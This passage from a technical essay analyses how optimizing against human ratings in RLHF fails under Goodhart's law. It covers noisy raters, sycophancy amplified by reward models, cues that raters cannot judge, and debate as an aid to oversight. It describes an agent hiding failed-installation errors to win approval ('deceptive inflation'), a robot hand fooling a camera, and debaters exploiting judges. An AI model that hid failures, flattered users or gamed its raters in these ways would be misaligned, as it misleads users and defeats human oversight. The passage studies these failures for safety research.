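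Errors that depend on quality can do harm even when they are normally distributed and average zero. Suppose half the answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. Raters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good answers and 2 on bad ones, perhaps because bad answers are harder to follow. Among answers that score at least 1, 62 percent are good. That share falls to half among answers that score at least 2, and to about one in two hundred among those that score at least 5. Bad answers score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so they make up nearly all of the highest scores.

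Gui and colleagues prove the general version, in which errors are normal and their variance depends on quality. Strong selection then leads to the quality level where the error variance is largest. In one of their simulations where this happened, the scores still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule out this result.

Because these errors are random, averaging the scores of more raters delays the reversal, though it doesn't prevent it. In the example, the share of good answers falls to half at a score of 2 however many raters are averaged. One rater gives a score of 2 or higher to 16 percent of answers. The average of four raters reaches 2 for only 2.3 percent, and the average of sixteen for about one in 32,000.

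Other kinds of dependence are less dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality and error be jointly normal and correlated. An extra point of approval then predicts a change in quality of

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U),

which is positive whenever quality varies more than error, whatever the correlation. It can be negative if error varies more and runs strongly against quality. But in that case approval and quality are negatively correlated from the start, which a developer could notice in a modest sample.

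Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and error has variance 4 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. If the error were independent of quality, selection could raise quality without limit. In this example, however, the highest scores come almost entirely from the middle group. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better answers within that group keep a slight advantage. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops improving expected quality.

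Gui and colleagues tested how often selection fails on real answers, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable results. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. For three of the reward models in those exceptions, selecting by score did worse than picking at random even at small *n*, and at *n* = 32 it lowered correctness by 8 to 17 percentage points. These results again concern reward models, and no comparable measurement exists for the human raters behind them.

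### Whether noise-driven means mild

A gap caused by random error may not be mild. Gui and colleagues study independent error that can take any value. They prove that expected quality is guaranteed never to fall as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the error density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition.

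When a rater is usually careful but occasionally careless, a higher score can be weaker evidence of quality. Suppose half the answers have quality 1 and half have quality 0, and the rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 99 percent of ratings and 5 in the rest. An answer that scores 2 is then 99 percent likely to have quality 1, but an answer that scores 4 is only 53 percent likely to, because almost every score of 4 comes from a careless rating. A developer would do better to choose the answer that scored 2.

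Even independent normal error can cause harm if the developer replaces the current answer whenever a new one has a positive measured gain. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a proposed change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise is accepted about one time in six. When it is accepted, its measured gain overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If most proposals are harmful, a long series of such replacements can make the system steadily worse, whereas best-of-*n* with the same noise would still beat a random choice from its own pool.

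When human raters score on a fixed scale, rare, independent mistakes will most likely make quality level off. Quality would fall below its starting point only if raters erred more often, or with worse consequences, on bad answers than on good ones. That is plausible for technical work, but nobody has measured it at the very top of the ranking, where strong selection operates. Ordinary checks would probably miss it. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until *n* is about 1/δ. A fault in the top ten-thousandth would therefore hardly appear in a test with 32 answers per prompt, but it would dominate the choice at *n* = 10,000, or 8.2 nats.

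## Features that raise ratings without raising quality

When raters share a bias, a policy can learn to produce the feature they overrate. The causal variant of Goodhart's law is the natural label for this failure, though it fits some optimization methods better than others.

### Three causal structures

*Goodhart Taxonomy* defines the causal variant as the case where proxy and goal are correlated, but not because the proxy causes the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three structures, which differ in whether the optimizer changes a shared cause of quality and approval, an intermediate step between them, or approval itself.

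The amount of detail in a reply can be a shared cause of quality and approval. A detailed reply to the programmer is more likely to include the step that matters, and it is also longer, which raters like. If training pushes every reply to the same high level of detail, quality may well improve, but the ratings become a poorer guide to further improvement. Suppose quality is detail plus an independent term, approval is detail plus another independent term, and all three have variance 1. The correlation between approval and quality is then 0.5 while detail varies and 0 once detail is fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall.

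Knowledge can produce a confident tone, which in turn wins a rater's approval, but a policy can learn the tone directly without the knowledge. The link between tone and knowledge may already be weak in language models. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain the model was internally. This suggests that a firm tone is a poor sign of knowledge in these models, although certainty is not the same as correctness.

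In the remaining structure, metric manipulation, the optimizer changes the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, as when a teacher changes the grades. Agreement is the cue closest to this. Endorsing the programmer's suspicion about the database library raises approval of the reply without improving the script. Agreement is a cause of the rating, not the rating itself, but Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where an agent changes an overlooked cause of the measure.

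The same cue can relate to quality in different ways. Extra length may come from useful detail or from padding, and agreeing with the programmer is correct if he is right. To find out whether a cue misleads raters, researchers need to vary the cue and measure quality separately.

### Evidence on tone, length and agreement

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made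 fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores given by other crowdworkers, but Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

The bias towards length looks smaller. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers are only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that human annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model that has seen few very long answers may not learn where people's preference reverses.

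Raters can also prefer longer answers when they are less accurate. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) picked out the 100 comparisons in a public dataset that looked most affected by length bias. The chosen answers often contained false information, and the rejected ones were more accurate. Because the method looks for biased comparisons, the result shows that such comparisons exist but not how common they are.

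Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied agreement with the user in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzing 15,000 comparisons from the same public dataset. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

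Sharma and colleagues tested raters on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers without internet access compared an answer that argued persuasively for the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. When they chose the wrong answer, either it had persuaded them or they already believed the misconception. Flattery cannot explain these mistakes, because the raters had not stated the misconception themselves.

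The researchers ran the same comparison with the preference model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45 percent of the time. It also scored sycophantic answers above an unexplained correction in 95 percent of cases, but that is weaker evidence of sycophancy because a correction without reasons is a poor answer even when it is right.

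People who rate answers to their own questions have more reason to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs. For an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Their preference is partly a rating error if the chatbot is meant to give advice,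 but may not be if it is meant to be good company.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants did not prefer a chatbot with extra sycophancy to the ordinary version and, if anything, liked it less. The paper suggests that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of sycophancy that users prefer. If so, the preference for agreement has an upper limit, as the preference for length does, and current models may be near it. The result would then be compatible with the other studies, which compare sycophantic chatbots with less agreeable ones.

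Some biases towards superficial features arise in the reward model rather than in human evaluators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that score a vague, wide-ranging answer above a specific one when most human evaluators prefer the specific one.

### How optimization amplifies a shared bias

The raters' biases in these studies are mostly modest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how optimization can turn such a bias into a dominant behavior. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, such as the programmer's suspicion about the library, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief (A = 1) and those that correct it (A = 0).

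The bias first enters the reward model. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. Averaging the log-odds over all such pairs gives

B = E[log(P / (1 − P))].

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the choices do not fit the model, agreeing answers still have the higher average reward when B is positive and large enough compared with the model's errors on these pairs.

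Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose 90 percent of them win 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent contain blunders and win 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but B, the gap in average reward, is about −0.1 because the answers with blunders score far lower than their competitors while the rest score only slightly higher.

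The reward then changes the policy. The ideal solution of KL-regularized training reweights each answer by e^(βr), where β is the weight given to reward, the inverse of the penalty weight that has the same letter in the RLHF objective above. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing answers changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

with both terms calculated over the starting policy's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when it goes together with a high exponential weight. When β is small, the change is approximately

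β · p(1 − p) · (average reward if agreeing − average reward if correcting),

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. Under weak optimization, the gap between the two averages thus decides the direction, although a few very high-scoring answers in one group can reverse it when optimization is strong.

For example, suppose that 20 percent of the policy's answers agree with a mistaken user and have a reward of 1, while the rest correct the user and have a reward of 0.5. A half-point lead means raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62 percent of comparisons. Reweighting multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β/2), which raises the share of agreeing answers to 40 percent at β = 2 and 83 percent at β = 6. Best-of-*n* selects an agreeing answer unless all *n* answers correct the user, so agreement reaches 36 percent at *n* = 2 and 83 percent at *n* = 8.

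The KL penalty does little to prevent this at moderate strength, because agreeing answers are already common in the starting policy. A policy that always agreed, but otherwise kept the same mix of answers, would be only log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the starting policy. The penalty gives more protection when the starting policy rarely endorses the falsehood. If only 1 percent of its answers agree, optimization at β = 6 raises that share to 17 percent.

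However, users are often right, and agreement is then the correct response. Suppose 80 percent of users are right, the starting policy agrees with 90 percent of them, and raters give agreement the same half-point bonus whether or not the user is right.

| Weight on reward (β) | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 88.0% |
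| 1 | 29% | 94% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 96% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 65% | 99% | 85.8% |
| 6 | 83% | 99% | 82.9% |

Overall accuracy rises slightly and then falls, although accuracy for mistaken users falls from the start. The effect of optimization depends on how agreement relates to quality within each prompt, because optimization changes the policy's answers but not the prompts it receives. A developer who looked at all prompts together would still find agreement sensible to reward, because 95 percent of agreeing answers are correct at β = 0, compared with 67 percent of the others.

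### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored the answers with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar for all three models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

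They next applied best-of-*n* to a different model's answers. Larger *n* produced more sycophancy on prompts where the average reward favored agreement, and less on the others. Some match was to be expected because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and now selected the answers, but the bias did carry over from one model's answers to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

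So the reward favored correction on most of these prompts, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized against Claude 2's preference model. Best-of-*n* with up to 32 answers made the selected answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their texts became more biased. The effect of a shared bias thus depends on the prompts and answers used in the optimization.

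The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gap could reflect the reward model's bias towards an encouraging tone rather than towards agreement.

As a remedy, they propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

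λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with 20 percent agreement, λ is 0.5 at every β. Both kinds of answer then have a reward of 0.5, and agreement stays at 20 percent. The penalty therefore prevents amplification but does not correct the sycophancy that was there before. Among policies that meet this condition, it gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF.

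Shapira and colleagues have not tested this correction in training, though earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measured agreement signal. The method must detect agreement and identify which user beliefs are false. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply accepts the user's framing, and optimizing against an imperfect detector may train the policy to agree in ways the detector misses.

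Using different raters might reduce the bias in the ratings themselves. Raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason applies most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. Nobody has yet tested this, but it matters for developers who train on ratings from their own users. In 2025, OpenAI blamed short-term preference signals for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

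### Selection and intervention

Whether this amplification is causal Goodhart depends on how the policy comes to agree more. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the causal variant does not occur when one only samples cases with a high proxy value, without intervening to produce that value. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of this variant.

By this test, the rise in agreement from 20 to 83 percent is not causal. Best-of-*n* picks from answers the starting policy has already written, and the ideal solution of KL-regularized training only changes how often each possible answer appears. Neither changes the quality of any answer or the approval it receives.

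Manheim and Garrabrant reach a similar classification. In their terms, agreement is an ignored additional cause, meaning that it affects approval alongside quality but the developer has overlooked it. Under selection, they call the effect worsened regressional if the extra cause behaves like the error the developer expected, and extremal if it does not. "Worsened regressional" understates the problem when the user is mistaken. With independent normal error, expected quality never falls as approval rises, but here it falls from the first step because raters overrate incorrect answers. "Extremal" does not fit well either, since a reply that agrees with the user is quite ordinary.

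Training can also change how a model writes, and the causal label then fits better. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones sound confident. Selecting only the confident answers raises accuracy from 50 to 67 percent, but training the model to use a confident tone in every answer leaves accuracy at 50 percent. A rater who judges by tone approves of both sets of answers equally, because all of them sound confident. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* makes the general point that a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not establish whether raising the surrogate will keep improving the target.

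Training can produce answers that are new for practical purposes. A language model gives every sequence of words some probability, so any trained policy is formally a reweighting of the original. But if the starting policy would write an answer only once in a billion attempts, best-of-*n* would need about a billion samples to find it, and a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the starting policy. Training also adjusts parameters that affect many prompts at once, so a confident tone learned on questions the model answers well can spread to questions it answers badly. The ideal formula does not describe this spread because it is applied to each prompt separately.

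We therefore need to measure how much of the change in a real system comes from selection and how much from intervention. Confident answers should remain about as accurate as before if training mainly selects, but their accuracy should fall towards the average for all answers if it mainly changes the tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score, which hints at the second pattern. However, this compares different models, and assertiveness may have swayed the raters who gave the scores.

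*Selection vs Control*, an essay by Abram Demski, explains why selection and control are hard to separate. A selection process can try many options without affecting the world, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, follows a single path, and each step affects what it can do next. Demski treats the two as loose clusters and notes that people often use selection to design controllers. RLHF is an example, since it selects a policy by scoring trial answers, and the resulting chatbot then acts on real users over the course of a conversation.

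*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) suggests separating the law's mechanisms from the processes that cause them. For human ratings, this means describing raters' errors separately from the optimization method. Raters overrate answers that agree with them whether a developer uses best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning. But only a process that changes how answers are written, or how people judge them, adds a causal effect in Garrabrant's sense.

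Persuasion can change how people judge. If a persuasive answer affects only its own rating, its persuasiveness is one more feature for best-of-*n* to select. But if the effect lasts, the answer also changes how the person rates later answers, so even sampling alters the measure. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues make a lasting effect plausible. After talking with the sycophantic chatbot, participants considered themselves more in the right about their conflict, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship. A person who is now surer of being right may well give a lower rating to the next answer that disagrees with them.

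The clearest causal case is tampering with the feedback itself. Normally quality is a cause of approval. A policy that edits the stored ratings acts on a second cause, W, that has no effect on quality:

V → U ← W.

A chatbot that only writes text for a rater cannot edit her stored ratings, though an agent with access to the training files might be able to. But W can also stand for the rater's beliefs, which a chatbot can change through what it writes.

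## Answers the rater cannot judge

A rater who overrates answers that agree with them does so on ordinary answers, so a modest sample can reveal the bias. Other rating errors hardly show in ordinary answers and become large only when optimization produces unusual ones. This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into model insufficiency and change of regime.

In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well only in the range where people observed it, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Suppose the quality of a reply of *w* hundred words is V = w − w²/20, and the rater's rule of thumb is U = w. Among replies of 100 to 400 words, the squared term subtracts at most a fifth of w, and the rule ranks every reply correctly. But quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls to zero at 2,000, while the rater's approval keeps rising.

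In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some threshold *a*:

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for. No amount of data from moderate winds would reveal this fault, whereas very precise data from ordinary replies might reveal the slight curve in the length example.

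### A correlation with an edge

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the extremal variant with two correlated normal variables, U and V. Points outside a circle around the average are discarded, to represent a limit on what is possible. As the number of points grows, choosing the one with the highest U at first improves both variables. Eventually the chosen point is at the edge of the circle, where U is at its maximum and V is close to zero.

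With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of three standard deviations, the circle removes about 3 percent of the points, and the remaining points still have a correlation of 0.77. Approximate results for best-of-*n* follow.

| Answers drawn | Approval of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality without the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
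| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

At an approval of 2.9, no possible answer has a quality above 0.77. A developer who tested with ten answers per prompt would see almost no sign of this. Adding raters would not help, because U here is a fixed property of each answer and contains no slips that averaging could remove.

A word limit could create such an edge. In a 500-word reply to the programmer, each sentence that reassures the rater leaves less room for the repair. Good replies contain both reassurance and repair, but the most reassuring reply would have no room for the repair.

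### Beyond a person's range

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and warns that weak optimization may give no hint that a proxy will fail under stronger optimization. It adds that nobody could trust a person's judgment of proposals strongly optimized to look good to that person. The problem would therefore remain even if an AI system judged value exactly as a human does.

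Raters notice some extremes, such as excessive length. A cue is more dangerous when they can't see that it has stopped indicating quality. In ordinary technical writing, someone who cites a page of the documentation has usually read it, so citations are a fair sign of care. A model trained on rater approval may learn to cite ten pages, three of which do not support its claims. A rater who has time to check only one citation, chosen at random, has a 30 percent chance of finding a bad one.

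Harder tasks can also cause a regime change, because the rater can check less of the answer. She can trace a ten-line script by hand, so her approval follows its quality. With a memory fault in a large program, she may have only tone, layout and plausibility to go on. Suppose her approval is *qV* + (1 − *q*)*A*, where *V* is the answer's quality, *A* is how good it looks, and *q* is the weight she can give to what she has checked. If *q* is 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, an extra point of appearance adds 0.1 to approval on an easy task and 0.9 on a hard one. Training on hard tasks then mostly improves appearance. Raters can also score a correct answer too low when it is better than they can recognize.

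One response is to optimize less. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted distribution of options. If the average overrating in that distribution is at most *c*, the expected overrating of the chosen option is at most *c/f*. With *c* = 0.1 points, choosing from the top tenth limits the expected overrating to 1 point, and choosing from the top hundredth limits it to 10. Best-of-*n* has a similar bound, *nc*, because it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before. Both bounds are useful only if *c* is small, meaning that raters judge ordinary answers well. On a task beyond the rater's competence, the rater may badly misjudge even ordinary answers, so mild optimization gives much less protection.

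### What fresh labels correct

A reward model's training data also covers only a limited range of answers. When optimization produces answers outside that range, new comparisons can correct the model if the rater recognizes the model's errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model meets this condition by definition, because its scores are treated as correct.

When raters cannot tell which answer is correct, new labels can make a reward model worse. Suppose the model has no data on a hard question and scores a correct and an incorrect answer equally, so training against it leaves their relative odds unchanged. Raters, judging by appearance, prefer the incorrect answer 60 percent of the time. After 10,000 new comparisons, the reward model scores the incorrect answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the incorrect answer over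 the correct one by 58.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for raters who see only part of what happened. Even with unlimited comparisons, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one whose results look best to the rater.

### What the rater does not see

The standard example is a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a rater watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the intended behavior. The robot placed its hand between the ball and the camera instead of grasping the ball. The system kept requesting comparisons of new clips as behavior changed, so a lack of fresh labels probably does not explain the failure. The rater could presumably recognize a grasp but could not judge depth from that angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the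 scene to make depth visible.

Lang and colleagues model this as follows. Let *s* be everything that happens and *o* the part the rater sees. She forms a belief about what could have produced *o*, and her approval is the expected quality under that belief:

U(s) = E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from her belief given o.

The rating error then splits into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

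E⁺ = max(0, U − V) and E⁻ = max(0, V − U).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average approval are both higher than a reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average quality are both lower than the reference policy's, meaning it sacrifices quality to make its work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

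Their main theorem compares the policy best for quality with the policy best for approval. If neither policy is best on both, the approval-seeking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because moving from the first policy to the second raises average approval and lowers average quality, which raises the average of U − V. That average equals the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻, so the average of E⁺ must have risen, the average of E⁻ must have fallen, or both.

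The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view, and that the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry model. It does not require the policy to intend anything, despite the word "deceptive". The gap between approval and quality disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, because she can then infer how often a good-looking result is bad. Real raters rarely know the policy's behavior this well, especially while training is changing it.

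The model concerns missing information. Similar reasoning applies when the rater sees the whole answer but lacks the time or knowledge to evaluate it. Lang and colleagues themselves see deceptive inflation in Wen and colleagues' experiment with time-limited raters.

### Hiding a failed installation

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with normal logging or with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

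The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failure subtracts 5, and a further penalty *r* if the agent hid it. Let *p* be the chance of success and *h* the rater's suspicion, the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA. The table sets *r* = 1.

| What the agent does | Quality (p = 0.5) | Approval (p = 0.5, h = 0.5) | Quality (p = 0.1) | Approval (p = 0.1, h = 0.9) |
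|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success and failure are equally likely, logging errors honestly is best, but hiding them earns more approval. The rater scores a silent log as the average of two possibilities, a harmless stop and a concealed failure, and that average is higher than the score for a visible failure. The average overestimation error is 1.5 points, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors stops earning more approval only when *h* exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here.

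Making the rater more suspicious does not always solve the problem. When the installation will probably fail, the best choice is to stop, but a suspicious rater takes the resulting lack of output as a sign of a cover-up. RLHF then selects a policy that attempts the installation with full logging, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a suspected cover-up. Quality falls from 1 to −2.5, even though the rater overestimates nothing. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

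Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and believe. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, this correction found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy hides errors. A developer would also need to know the rater's beliefs, which the researchers could specify in their small examples.

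### Whether the robot hand is extremal or causal

The robot hand fits the causal variant in one respect. A real grasp normally produces an image of a grasp, which leads the rater to approve. The robot produced that image without grasping anything.

By Garrabrant's test, however, a causal failure should vanish if we only sample cases with high approval. Suppose a randomly moving arm grasps the object in one clip out of 10,000, and covers it from the camera's viewpoint without grasping it in one out of 1,000. If we select the clips that look like a grasp, 91 percent of them will not be grasps, even though we haven't intervened. The rater assumes that a hand covering an object is holding it, which works for people and well-functioning robots but not for a randomly moving arm. That is a change of regime, although it comes more from the source of the clips than from the strength of the optimization.

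Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related case, in which an AI system manipulates the people whose values it should learn. They say one could call it extremal, because the highest-scoring options belong to an unusual cluster, or causal, because the intervention breaks a correlation, or perhaps a fifth type. The extremal and causal labels are both correct for the robot hand, but the extremal one is more useful to a developer. The rater judges well only under a limited range of conditions, and OpenAI's white lines widened that range. Switching from training to selection fixes a purely causal failure, but it could have left the false grasps in place.

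### Whether help moves the limit

For text, the counterpart of the white lines is a second AI system that points out what the rater would miss. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after).

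For training, it matters more that accuracy rose above half than how much it rose. Labels that are right 41 percent of the time favor the false statement on average, and further optimization would amplify that error, while labels that are right 58 percent of the time favor the true statement. But an average of 58 percent may include questions on which most people still choose the false statement, and training on those questions would favor the false statement too.

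Combining judges' votes and weighting them by confidence helped further, with accuracy rising from 45.8 percent before debate to 65.3 percent after. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not help (accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after). Keeping only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 percent but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments. A developer could use that filter to decide which ratings to train on, though a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

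*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. The gain was largest, at 15.2 percent, among people who already held mainstream beliefs. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate, and language models assigned personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

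*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simpler aids for people, including research guidelines written by a model. Experts judged many of these guidelines unhelpful.

With models as judges, results vary more. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when help works, using only model judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. (The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to detecting correct and incorrect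 solutions.)

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct from incorrect solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking after the critic's statement. In one of these pairings, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

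The successful critics helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This raises the maximum accuracy that selection can achieve. If one answer in ten is correct and the judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer is correct 31 percent of the time. If the judge accepts only 10 percent of wrong answers, that rises to 47 percent.

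Debate seems to help more reliably when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks competence. In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Without hidden information, it did not consistently improve on judges answering unaided. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems. They also cite a finding that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to critique, so the better critiques may not make up for the added difficulty.

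Training models on the assisted judgments would be a harder test of these gains. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade, so their 57.6 percent figure applies to arguments that were not optimized against these judges. The evidence from training comes from studies with model judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had one model propose a solution, a second criticize it and the first reply, and then a model judged the debate. Carro and colleagues call this paper the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, meaning high reward for work that does not deserve it, compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also describe a study in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Debaters may be able to exploit human judges in the same way, since a person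 who cannot check an answer may also be unable to check the criticism of it, and will then favor whichever side sounds better.

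## When a model counts as the rater's adversary

A debater exploits its judge in some sense when it persuades them of claims they cannot check, and so does a robot hand when it happens to block the camera. Whether either counts as an adversary depends on the definition, and the definitions in use have quite different requirements.

### A different goal, a reward, or manipulation

*Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the adversarial variant as a conflict between someone who optimizes a proxy U to get V and an agent who wants something else, W, and knows about the proxy. Since V and W compete for the same resources, the agent gains by making high values of U coincide with high values of W. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height.

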